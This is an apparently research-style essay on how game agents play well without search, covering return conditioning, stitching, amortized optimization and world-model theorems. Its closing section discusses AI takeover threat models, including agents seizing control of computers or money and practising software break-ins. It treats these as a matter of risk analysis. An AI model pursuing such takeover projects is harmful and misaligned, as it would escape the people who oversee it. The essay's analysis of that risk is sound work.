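Return conditioning, the method behind Decision Transformer, can fail badly in games of chance. Suppose a player can either take a certain 1 point or make a bet that wins 10 points one time in ten and otherwise loses 5. The bet is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 points on average. The recordings contain ten safe choices and ten bets, one of which paid off. A model trained on these recordings and given a target of 10 points will choose the bet, because only a bet ever scored 10, and will lose 3.5 points on average.

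If the user asks for 10 points, the network looks for actions that went with a return of 10. Only the lucky bet did, so the network bets every time and loses 3.5 points per game on average. The nine losing bets don't count against this choice, because their returns-to-go were −5 and the user didn't ask for −5. In general, the network learns

p(a | R) ∝ p(a) · p(R | a)

This depends on how often recorded players chose the action and how often it led to exactly the return R. The action's average result doesn't appear in the formula.

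Asking an agent for a lower score doesn't always help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one action always earns 1 point, while a gamble earns 1 point half the time but averages −2.5. If the recorded players choose each action equally often, a third of the games that earn 1 point come from the gamble. An agent asked for 1 point therefore gambles a third of the time and averages ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17. More recordings don't fix this, because they only make the network's estimate of these proportions more exact.

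Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a game reached it reveals nothing extra about how random events turned out. A final score usually fails this test. Their method, ESPER, replaces it in three steps:

1. Sort the recorded games into groups, so that a game's group helps predict the player's actions but not the random events.
2. Label each game with its group's average return.
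3. Train the network as before, using these averages as targets.

In the betting example, the groups are the safe choices, with an average of 1, and the bets, with an average of −3.5. Asking for the highest average now leads to the safe choice, and 1 is the best possible average in the table.

| Game | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent moves | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
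| 2048, a number puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Tests on Atari and simulated robots hid this problem because both are nearly deterministic.

### Combining parts of mediocre games

Another failure occurs even without chance. A player may need to combine the beginning of one recorded game with the end of another, which researchers call *stitching*. Suppose the recordings contain three walks on a small graph:

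| Walk | Return |
|---|---|
| A → B → D | 0 |
| C → B → G | 10 |
| A → E | 2 |

The best route from A goes through B to G and earns 10 points, but no recorded walk takes it, so the training data never pairs A with a return of 10. The recorded walks from A earn 0 points when they go to B and 2 when they go to E. If the user asks for 10 points at A, the network may well choose E, because 2 is closer to 10.

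Q-learning finds the route even though its two steps come from different walks. It learns that B is worth 10, because the best move from there leads to G. The step from A to B is therefore also worth 10 (ignoring the discount), compared with 2 for the step to E.

Decision Transformer can fail even without the walk to E. Once the agent reaches B, its history includes A, and the only recorded walk from A through B went on to D. A network given only the current position and the target could choose G. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) tested both cases. When there was no distracting route, a network without history succeeded and Decision Transformer failed completely. Both failed when a distracting route was present.

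The problem is severe in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and the recordings contain few complete routes. In the results Janner and colleagues list, Decision Transformer scored 0 on all four datasets from the larger mazes. A Q-learning method averaged 63.2 over all five datasets, and Trajectory Transformer averaged 84.0 when its beam search used the Q-learning method's values. Search helped considerably here, but only with values learned by a method that could combine different recordings.

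This seems to conflict with an example from Chen and colleagues, whose network found shortest paths after training only on random walks. But on a small graph, random walks will probably include a good route from almost every starting point, so the network has to do little stitching.

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) lists several remedies. One uses Q-learning to correct the returns-to-go before training. In the example, it would change the label on the A-to-B step from 0 to 10, so that a request for 10 leads to B. Another varies how much history the network reads, which could help it ignore how it reached B. Better data can also help. In *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (2025), a robot arm learned to combine two crossing movements only when the experimenters added random noise to the actions during recording, which made the paths overlap more.

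Many of the remedies for luck and stitching bring back the averages or learned values that Decision Transformer was designed to avoid. Grigsby and colleagues' Pokémon agents use a critic from the start, so they don't depend on a single battle's result to judge a move.

### What recordings reveal about consequences

Decision Transformer learns which actions went with a given result in the recordings, but to choose well, an agent needs to know what result an action would cause. If a recorded bet won by luck, for example, the model can associate that bet with winning even though it would usually lose. Averaging the results of all recorded bets corrects this mistake.

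Averages can mislead too, if the recorded players had information the network lacks. Suppose a treasure lies behind the left or right door with equal probability, and the recorded players all knew which. They all found it, so both actions have a perfect average, and a value network would rate each as a certain success. An agent without the players' information would find the treasure only half the time. Playing a few games would reveal the error, but offline training doesn't allow the agent to play.

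An agent that imitates these players can make the mistake worse. After it goes left, its own action becomes part of the sequence it reads. In the recordings, players went left only when the treasure was there, so the network may continue as if it were. Reed and colleagues call such errors "self-delusion" and warn that Gato could perform the wrong task when several tasks look alike. Showing Gato a successful demonstration first reduces the risk.

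Recordings of random play don't have this problem, because hidden knowledge can't influence random choices. In the key-and-door test, games that included taking the key succeeded more often because the key opened the door. The supervised chess transformers avoid the problem because their dataset includes Stockfish's scores for moves that nobody played.

Gato and Decision Transformer were trained only to predict actions (and text, in Gato's case), though they might have implicitly learned something about what follows an action. Transformers can also be trained to predict this directly. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) trains Gato's architecture to do so and then plans with the predictions. Dreamer 4 likewise learned a world model from recordings, though its predictions could still be wrong for actions that players rarely took.

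## Whether search and simulation during training count as foresight

The 270M chess transformer plays without search, but it learned to reproduce the results of Stockfish's searches of every legal move in 530 million positions. AlphaZero's policy network likewise learned from the visit counts of its own tree search. So perhaps these networks aren't examples of competence without foresight. On this argument, a search program looked ahead earlier, training stored the results in the weights, and the network plays well because of that earlier search.

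Some networks do have this history, but that doesn't establish that good play without search always requires it, or that look-ahead during training counts as foresight in the trained agent.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, describes two ways to solve a problem such as choosing a move. A *direct* optimizer works out an answer for the situation in front of it. An *amortized* optimizer learns a function from past situations and their solutions, then applies that function to new situations. In a position s, the two choose a move like this:

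- Direct: compare the legal moves a and play the one with the highest score(s, a).
- Amortized: during training, find the weights θ that minimise the total loss(f_θ(s′), y) over many positions s′ with known solutions y. During play, choose the move that f_θ(s) ranks highest.

Monte Carlo tree search is a direct optimizer, which compares moves afresh in every new position. Single-pass play relies on amortized optimization, which compares settings of the network's weights and happens only during training.

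The computation used for search in training can be spread over the moves the network later plays without search. AlphaGo Zero's training ran a search of 1,600 simulations at each of roughly 4.4 billion positions (29 million games of about 150 moves). Each later move chosen in a single pass through the network saves one such search, so after about 4.4 billion of these moves, the network would have saved as much search as its training used. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to adjust the weights, and moves chosen in a single pass are also much worse than moves chosen with search.

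With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best move, while an amortized one only fits its dataset as well as possible. If Stockfish scored fortresses incorrectly in the training positions, a network that fit those scores perfectly would make the same errors.

Most strong systems combine a learned policy with a planner. Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation", a commentary on the essay, points out that the policy can guide the planner and that the planner can improve the data from which the policy learns.

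### What the network absorbs from a search

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what AlphaZero's visit counts compute. As the search runs, the share of visits that each move receives approaches the policy y that maximises

Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / y(a))

Here q(a) is the average value the search found for move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for it. The first sum rewards policies that favour high-value moves. The second is a penalty for moving away from the network's policy, the same penalty that *Beyond Search-Imitation* uses in fine-tuning. Its weight is λ = c√N / (M + N) for N simulations and M legal moves, so the network's original preferences count for less as the search gets longer. The exact solution is

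y(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The earlier Go example, with its extension, cut and corner move, closely fits this formula. The table also shows a search of only eight simulations, assuming the average values were already the same.

| Move | Network's p | Value q | Visits, 8 simulations | Exact y, 8 | Visits, 1,600 simulations | Exact y, 1,600 |
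|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | 0.60 | +0.07 | 0.625 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cut | 0.25 | +0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Corner | 0.15 | +0.07 | 0.125 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

After 1,600 simulations, the visits nearly match the exact solution. After eight, they have hardly moved from the network's policy, while the exact solution already gives the cut a little more weight. Grill and colleagues therefore suggest training on the exact solution when searches are short. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the exact solution intuitively as the policy at which every move has the same PUCT total, which is 0.217 in the example with 1,600 simulations.

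Model-free methods use updates of the same form as AlphaZero's, which raise the probability of actions with high values and penalise large changes to the policy. But AlphaZero gets those values by trying moves on a model of the game, while a model-free agent gets them from moves it has played. If AlphaZero's training contains foresight, it is in the values, because the step that trains the network on them is ordinary learning.

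*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* proposes a variant of the search that is certain to improve the policy, but only if its action values are correct.

A network usually learns only part of what its search finds. The chess network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* trained on searches of 300 to 800 visits. It rates 1,658 when it plays from its policy alone, 2,456 when it searches 100 positions per move, and 3,251 when it searches 100,000. Even the 100-position search, which is much smaller than those used in training, adds about 800 points.

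### Predicted or experienced

Search is only one way for training to reveal the consequences of an action. The table compares it with three others.

| Training | Examples | Source of the consequences | Predicted or experienced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then imitation | AlphaZero, the 270M transformer | a search that uses the rules | predicted |
| Imagined play | DreamerV3 | a learned world model | predicted |
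| Trial and error in a simulator | DQN, OpenAI Five, QZero | the game, after the agent has acted | experienced |
| Records of others' play | Decision Transformer, Gato | the game, after someone else has acted | experienced by another player |

Many systems mix these methods. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some learned models that supply extra training steps, short continuations or all the experience a policy trains on, and others that are used to choose actions during play.

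Trial and error involves some prediction. DQN, for example, estimates how much reward will follow each action. But the agent sees the next state only after it has acted, and it has to continue from there, whereas a search can undo the move. Go-Explore can also undo moves, by reloading a saved game, so using a simulator doesn't by itself determine whether a method counts as trial and error or as search.

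A network trained on recorded games can learn from moves that the players chose by looking ahead. AlphaGo's first policy network imitated strong human players, who had presumably calculated many of their moves. But Decision Transformer learned to fetch a key by training on recordings of random play, which involved no planning.

### Expert Iteration in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed nearly the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero's in the year it appeared, and described it in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They call it Expert Iteration because the network learns by imitating an expert, the tree search.

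In the board game Hex, two players take turns claiming hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Draws are impossible. Using a 9-by-9 board, researchers first trained a network to imitate an ordinary tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move and evaluated positions by random play. Without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. So a network can absorb roughly all the strength of a search, at least when the search is fairly weak.

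The search guided by this network won 97% of its games against the original search. Doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave a win rate of only 56%.

Anthony and colleagues then compared Expert Iteration with a policy gradient method as ways to improve the network further. The policy gradient method learns from wins and losses, as AlphaGo did in its second training stage. They used the same network design for both, measured training by the number of network evaluations, and averaged the results over five runs. Expert Iteration produced stronger networks sooner and varied less from run to run. The researchers attribute this to the search, which considers several replies to each move, so the network doesn't learn plans that work only against its current opponent.

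This is good evidence that search is an efficient way to train a network in Hex. It is weaker evidence about whether a network needs search during training, because both methods started from the network that had already learned from a tree search.

### Removing search from MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues tested more directly how much search contributes. They trained versions of MuZero that searched deeply for some purposes and not for others. The eight tasks included 9×9 Go, Sokoban, Ms. Pac-Man and Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up and balance a two-part pendulum. An untrained agent scores 0 in the table, and the full MuZero scores 100.

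| Deep search used for | Median of eight tasks | 9×9 Go | Sokoban | Ms. Pac-Man | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Training targets | 68.5 | 48.8 | 69.4 | 46.0 | −0.1 |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 27.7 |
| Both uses in training | 90.3 | 55.5 | 88.1 | 92.5 | 32.6 |
| Training and final play | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Search in training raises the median score from 46.7 to 90.3, and search during final play adds only the last ten points. In most of these tasks, the network keeps most of the benefit when it plays without search. Go and Acrobot are the exceptions. The Go agent won 72% of its games against the program Pachi with search and 40% without it.

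Searching just two steps ahead during training also gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go, though Go kept improving with deeper search. The version without deep search still compares actions one step ahead, but Hamrick and colleagues note that an ordinary action-value network could replace this step. Almost half of MuZero's median score therefore doesn't seem to depend on planning more than one step ahead. All versions ran for the same number of training steps, so it's unclear whether the weaker ones would have caught up with more training.

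### The exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training it takes to replace search during play. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on Hex boards of different sizes, then had models for the 9×9 board play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes per move. With ten times as much computation in training, a model could reach the same strength using about one-fifteenth as much computation in play, down to a search of a single node.

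An agent that searches 225 nodes per move needs only 15 to play equally well if it gets ten times as much training. With a hundred times as much training, it needs only one node, which is roughly single-pass play.

That pays off only for an agent that plays a great deal. One small network that can learn perfect play on this board takes about 500,000 operations per evaluation, so 224 fewer evaluations save 112 million operations per move. If the original training took 10¹⁵ operations, the extra training takes about 10¹⁷, and the agent has to make almost 900 million moves to recover the cost. (This assumes that the network stays the same size.)

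In the range where strength rises steadily, ten times the training adds about 500 Elo points. If fifteen times the search adds the same amount, each doubling of search adds about 128 points, which is between the typical figures for chess and Go. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that training has a similar effect in Connect Four and Pentago, but the exchange rate between training and search comes only from Hex.

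Jones had expected search during play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones thinks the main difference is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. The easy exchange fits the idea that a network stores the results of earlier searches. But training always used searches of 64 nodes, as *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) notes in reanalysing the data. The experiment therefore shows how training that includes search can replace search during play, but not how much trial and error training would have needed without search.

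### Backgammon without tree search

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes an older program, a network that learned to play backgammon at a high level by playing against itself, with no tree search in its training. Players roll dice before each move, and with 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, a search would have to cover several hundred continuations at every ply.

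TD-Gammon's network estimates the chances of each result from a position. The program chooses its moves by one-ply value play, which also generated all the training games. After each move, training changes the weights w by

Δw = α · (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) · Σ λ^{t−k} · ∇Y_k

where Y_t is the estimate at step t, α is a small constant, and the sum covers all positions k up to t. The gradient ∇Y_k is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k. If White's estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 58%, the error is +0.08, and training raises the earlier estimate. It also raises the estimates for positions before that, by less the further back they are. With λ at 0.7, a position two steps earlier gets 0.49 of the correction. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

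The network reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games with only the raw board as input. Tesauro then added hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade, and the new version lost to world-class players by only about a quarter of a point per game over 51 games. Later versions also searched two plies during play, and one finished a 40-game session a single point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie.

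Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought the program was better than he was in complicated positions that depend on judgement. He found it weaker in some technical positions where a person can calculate the answer. Tesauro expected a three-ply search to fix many of its endgame errors. Chess and Go networks have similar trouble with forced sequences.

TD-Gammon still learned from its own predictions. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, removed even those from the learning method. They started with a network whose 3,980 weights were all zero, and repeated three steps:

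1. Make a copy of the network and add small random changes to its weights.
2. Play a few games between the two, using the same dice rolls for both sides in turn.
3. If the changed copy wins nearly all of them, move the original's weights 5% of the way toward it.

After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good program. The training kept some of the changes from networks that happened to play better and so won more games. It never estimated what an action would lead to, though the networks still chose their moves by one-ply value play.

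The result is far below TD-Gammon's level, and Pollack and Blair credit much of it to backgammon itself. The dice lead self-play into varied positions, and a single roll can reverse a game, so a network rarely gets stuck repeating one poor strategy. Chess and Go have no dice, but QZero still learned Go without search in training, so dice can't be essential for learning a board game this way.

### The case that foresight has only moved

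The strongest argument for counting search during training as foresight is that the network's later play depends on it. Without search, AlphaZero's network would have had no stronger player to copy. When the trained network plays a sacrifice instantly, it does so because earlier searches followed similar sacrifices to the end.

A network can also lose some of what it learned from search if it continues training without it. *Beyond Search-Imitation* took a network trained on search and trained it further on games played without search. When nothing kept the network close to its original policy, its typical probability of playing out a whole mate in five fell to 7% of its earlier value, while short mates became more likely. A penalty for moving away from the original policy preserved what the network had learned from search. It prevented the decline and slightly raised the probability for mates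 of every length. The decline may, however, be due to the policy's general loss of variety.

A broader version of the argument also counts trial and error in a simulator as foresight. OpenAI Five lost an enormous number of practice games before it played the world champions, and those losses did not count against it in the match. In that sense, training in a simulator serves the same purpose as foresight, because the agent can learn from the consequences of its mistakes before they matter.

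On the broader version, losing a practice game counts as foresight, but then so does almost any learning from experience, including Pollack and Blair's random changes. The claim that competence requires foresight then means little more than that it requires learning or selection, which hardly anyone disputes. The narrower claim, that something must have predicted consequences during training, is more interesting, and QZero and the backgammon networks are good evidence against it as a general rule.

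### The case that the deployed agent has none

The opposing view is that search counts as foresight only if the agent does it while playing. Deleting the search code after training changes none of a policy network's moves. If trial and error happened to produce exactly the same weights as AlphaZero's training, the two networks would play identically in every position, even though only one had learned from search. The earlier search explains how the network became good, but it isn't part of what the network does when it chooses a move.

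This argument rules out explicit search during play, but the network could still make predictions internally, and Leela's policy network does seem to use information about future moves. Millidge doubts that a fixed number of layers is enough for a powerful direct optimizer, though some readers of the essay reply that nobody knows what such an optimizer requires. The training method can't show whether an agent plans internally, since the Sokoban agent learned to plan from model-free training.

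The two views mostly answer different questions. One is what it takes to produce a competent agent, and search during training matters there because it is often an efficient method, though not the only one. The other is what an agent has to compute while acting. Answering that requires examining the finished network, because a network can owe its skill to foresight during training and use none when it plays.

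### When the rules change after training

The difference matters most when the game changes. Suppose the rules of Hex are reversed, so that the player who connects two sides loses. A program that searches with the new rules will avoid connecting when its search can reach the end of the game. Earlier in the game, its old value network still gives high scores to positions close to connecting, which can mislead the search. A policy network that has only stored good moves will keep playing towards a connection.

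Both views predict this failure but imply different remedies. If competence depends on foresight, adapting requires looking ahead under the new rules, either during play or in another round of training with search. If it doesn't, training on enough new games without search should work. QZero's success suggests that such training could be enough, though QZero learned Go from scratch and didn't have to unlearn another game first.

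Stored skill may partly carry over to a new situation, which is a smaller change than new rules. The small chess transformer lost about 500 rating points when the pieces started on shuffled squares, but it still played better than random. Millidge expects an amortized agent's performance in new situations to be limited by how well its network generalises, while a direct optimizer with enough computation can find behaviour unlike anything it has done before.

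Hamrick and colleagues tested whether search during play helps in this way. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game, then put them in mazes of a different kind. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and larger searches made play worse. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. Even with the perfect simulator, though, scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new mazes.

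Another test in familiar conditions replaced MuZero's tree search with one that tried every action in turn and ignored the policy network. The agents then played much worse than with no search, even when the simulator was perfect, probably because the value network was unreliable for actions the policy would rarely choose. Accurate predictions of what happens next didn't help much when the agent misjudged the value of the resulting positions.

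## What game results show about AI agents in the open world

Strong play without search bears on an argument about AI risk. A dangerous project in the open world, such as taking and keeping control of computers or money, has many steps, and people will try to stop it. The argument is that an agent can carry out such a project only if it can predict the results of its actions, and that today's AI systems can't. If so, they aren't dangerous in this way, whatever goals training has given them.

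Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds both parts of this view. He tells Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that an intelligent system “has to be able to predict the consequences of its actions” and that large language models are “completely incapable” of it. In October 2026, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried about extinction at all. Later that month in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI doesn't understand the real world well enough, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made a similar criticism of language models.

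LeCun is confident partly because current AI lacks a world model, but also because he expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that proper standards can make its development safe. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to plan. If the lack of a world model keeps current AI harmless, success at AMI Labs would remove that protection.

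### What the search-free players refute

Search-free agents such as the 270M chess transformer and AlphaStar already beat most human players at their games, which looks like a counterexample to the argument.

How much the game results refute depends on the definition of "world model". LeCun defines it as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action (Brown University, 2026). Researchers also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

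The game results show that an agent can be very good at a game without a world model, if that means a separate component that the agent consults before acting. They show much less if predictions inside a network also count, since the Sokoban agent and Leela's policy network both represent what will follow from their moves. The claim that competence requires a world model is plausible only under this broader definition, but then nobody can tell from a language model's design that it lacks one. The claim that current systems have no world model is easy to support only if the term means a separate component.

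### What games supply

Agents may need explicit prediction to act competently outside games, even if they don't need it to play well. Games help an agent learn in four ways that the open world often doesn't.

| Help | In games | In the open world |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A bishop moves the same way in every game | Laws, software and people's habits change, sometimes in response to the agent |
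| A clear score | A win, a loss or a number of points | It may take years to learn whether a decision was good, and people may still disagree |
| Millions of retries | AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself | A failed attempt can cost money, injure someone or alert an opponent |
| Cheap, exact simulation | The Atari emulator is the game itself | Simulations of people and markets are rough |

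Open-world tasks vary in how much of this help they have. Programming and mathematics have most of it, because a computer can easily run a program's tests or check a proof thousands of times. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, note that research on reasoning in language models has concentrated on these two fields because their answers are easy to verify. LeCun exempts both fields from his criticism for a different reason. He thinks language models do well in them because the work is mostly manipulating symbols.

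The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If LeCun is right, language models should stay weak at tasks that depend on the physical world. If progress depends on easy checking, they should improve at any task for which someone can build a good simulator and a reliable score.

Some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into common software, resemble games in that an agent can practise on copies as often as its developers let it, and success is obvious. Seizing control of a government is very different because nobody can rehearse it under realistic conditions, and the people involved would behave differently after one failed attempt.

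### Chess from unfamiliar positions

The open world also presents an agent with situations unlike those in its training. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) studied how a chess network performs in such situations. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on ChessBench positions to predict Stockfish's best move. Before training, they removed all positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. They let the network choose illegal moves so that the test would show whether it had learned the rules.

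| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56% | 79% |
| More pieces of one kind than a game starts with | 97% | 30% | 40% |
| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 98% | 31% | 46% |
| Starting positions in Chess960 | 96% | 23% | 52% |
| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90% | 2% | 4% |

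Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game.

The network nearly always plays a legal move, even with many knights on the board, so it seems to have learned how the pieces move and not just which moves are common. It is less good at finding strong moves in unfamiliar positions. For Chess960, this weakness is smaller than the table suggests, because a starting position has many good moves and the network may choose a different one from Stockfish. In puzzles, which usually have only one good move, unfamiliar pieces made little difference. The network found Stockfish's move in 68% of puzzles with such pieces and 71% of ordinary ones.

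Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. Relative to their average, the network was about 240 Elo points weaker in Chess960 than in ordinary chess. It did even worse in Horde, a variant where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. It finished last there, with 31 wins in 250 games as White. It did somewhat better as Black, perhaps because capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too.

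The unfamiliar starting positions of Chess960 weakened the network's results much less on Lichess, where it played people and bots, than against Stockfish. On Lichess it was rated higher than 48.5% of players in standard chess and 42.9% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people rely heavily on familiar patterns and memorised openings, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

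This network, which reached a rating of only about 1,550 in games even faster than blitz, is far weaker than the one Ruoss and colleagues put on Lichess. Nobody has run the same tests on the strongest search-free networks, so we don't know whether they depend more or less on familiar positions.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

Unlike a chess network, which has one goal, a general agent has to pursue whatever goal it receives. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach many different multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover those predictions without looking inside it.

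The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change.
- The agent takes a goal as input and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

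The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can press a button that works 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to find this number from the robot's choices. The experimenter sets a goal that the robot can reach in either of two ways:

- Step left, then press the button ten times and have it work at most k times.
- Step right, then press the button ten times and have it work more than k times.

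The robot can't influence how often the button works, so its best option is to step toward the more likely outcome. The experimenter repeats this with different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The robot switches from right to left at k = 7, so the experimenter estimates the probability as 7/10. Repeating this for every state, action and possible result gives a complete set of transition probabilities, which is a world model. The robot only has to be competent at bets of this kind, not at every possible goal.

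A less competent robot may choose wrongly when the two chances are close. With δ at 0.4, it could step right at k = 7, since 38% is just above 0.6 × 62%. The experimenter would then estimate 0.8. In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 when the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, and 0.07 when it can handle 101. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

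The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with one fixed goal, because the proof depends on giving the same agent many different goals. In the corridor with the treasure, the best policy is to go right in every room whether the doors always open or stick half the time, so we can't learn anything about the doors from the agent's choices. Nor does the theorem imply that a chess network that only tries to win must contain a world model, though Leela's network seems to contain part of one.

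The assumptions are strict, but the result seems to hold even when some of them fail. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the competence assumption. Even so, the recovered models became more accurate, on average, as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to partly hidden environments. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) also covers partly hidden environments, provided the experimenter can restart them.

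The theorem supports LeCun's view that a generally capable agent must be able to predict consequences. But it makes the absence of a built-in world model less reassuring, because an agent that reliably completes many kinds of long task must have learned one, even if its designers never intended it to. Finding out whether an agent has one requires testing what it can do. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this knowledge to plan, as Richens and colleagues point out. Nor does it rule out that an agent trained for a single harmful task could do without a world model.

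### Language models reason before they act

Language-model agents can be given many different goals. Unlike a chess network, most of them write out their reasoning, often at length, before choosing an action. Because the network reads what it has already written, it can propose an action, work out what would probably follow, and reject it.

Written reasoning lets a language model consider consequences before it acts, which single-pass play doesn't allow. Dionisopoulos and colleagues call this "self-guided search". LeCun denies that language models can really search. He told Gamble that they "just produce an answer, a token", and he considers written reasoning a very inefficient workaround. An older language model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, is more like the chess networks because it gives its move without any written reasoning. Its estimated chess rating is about 1,700.

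A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its action. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on chess in two ways, each followed by reinforcement learning. One version first learned to name the best move immediately. It later played well, but its reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. The other version first learned lines of four to six moves, counting both sides. It played about as well, and its reasoning agreed with its moves. So a model that appears to deliberate may be choosing its action much as a policy network would.

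### Games that the agent has never seen

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, is the clearest recent test of prediction in unfamiliar conditions. An agent has to discover what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. When Chollet (2026) introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

That gap closed within months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July. For November, it lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 98% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. Many smaller models still score below 10%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the ARC Prize competition, which ended in December, scored 72.56% with a program that can run offline.

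Scores depend heavily on what the model can carry over from one turn to the next. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its hidden reasoning. In the second setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so it can't have relied on the long trial and error that Agent57 needed, at least during the test.

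In its notes, Astra recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which actions it planned to take, using a compact notation that it invented for each game. In another setup, it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols. It also wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Other developers have built this approach into their agents. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes Tycho, which can build a runnable model of the game, test it against observations and plan with it. Tycho scored 100% on the public games.

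These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions. But Astra built an explicit model of each game and planned with it, so the results don't show that an agent can be competent without foresight.

Game results also come from worlds that are easier than the real one. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic, have fixed goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, adds chance. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went from struggling with it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty in six months. However, their training data may have included text about the game.

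Progress on ordinary work is less complete. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from their own research organisation, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

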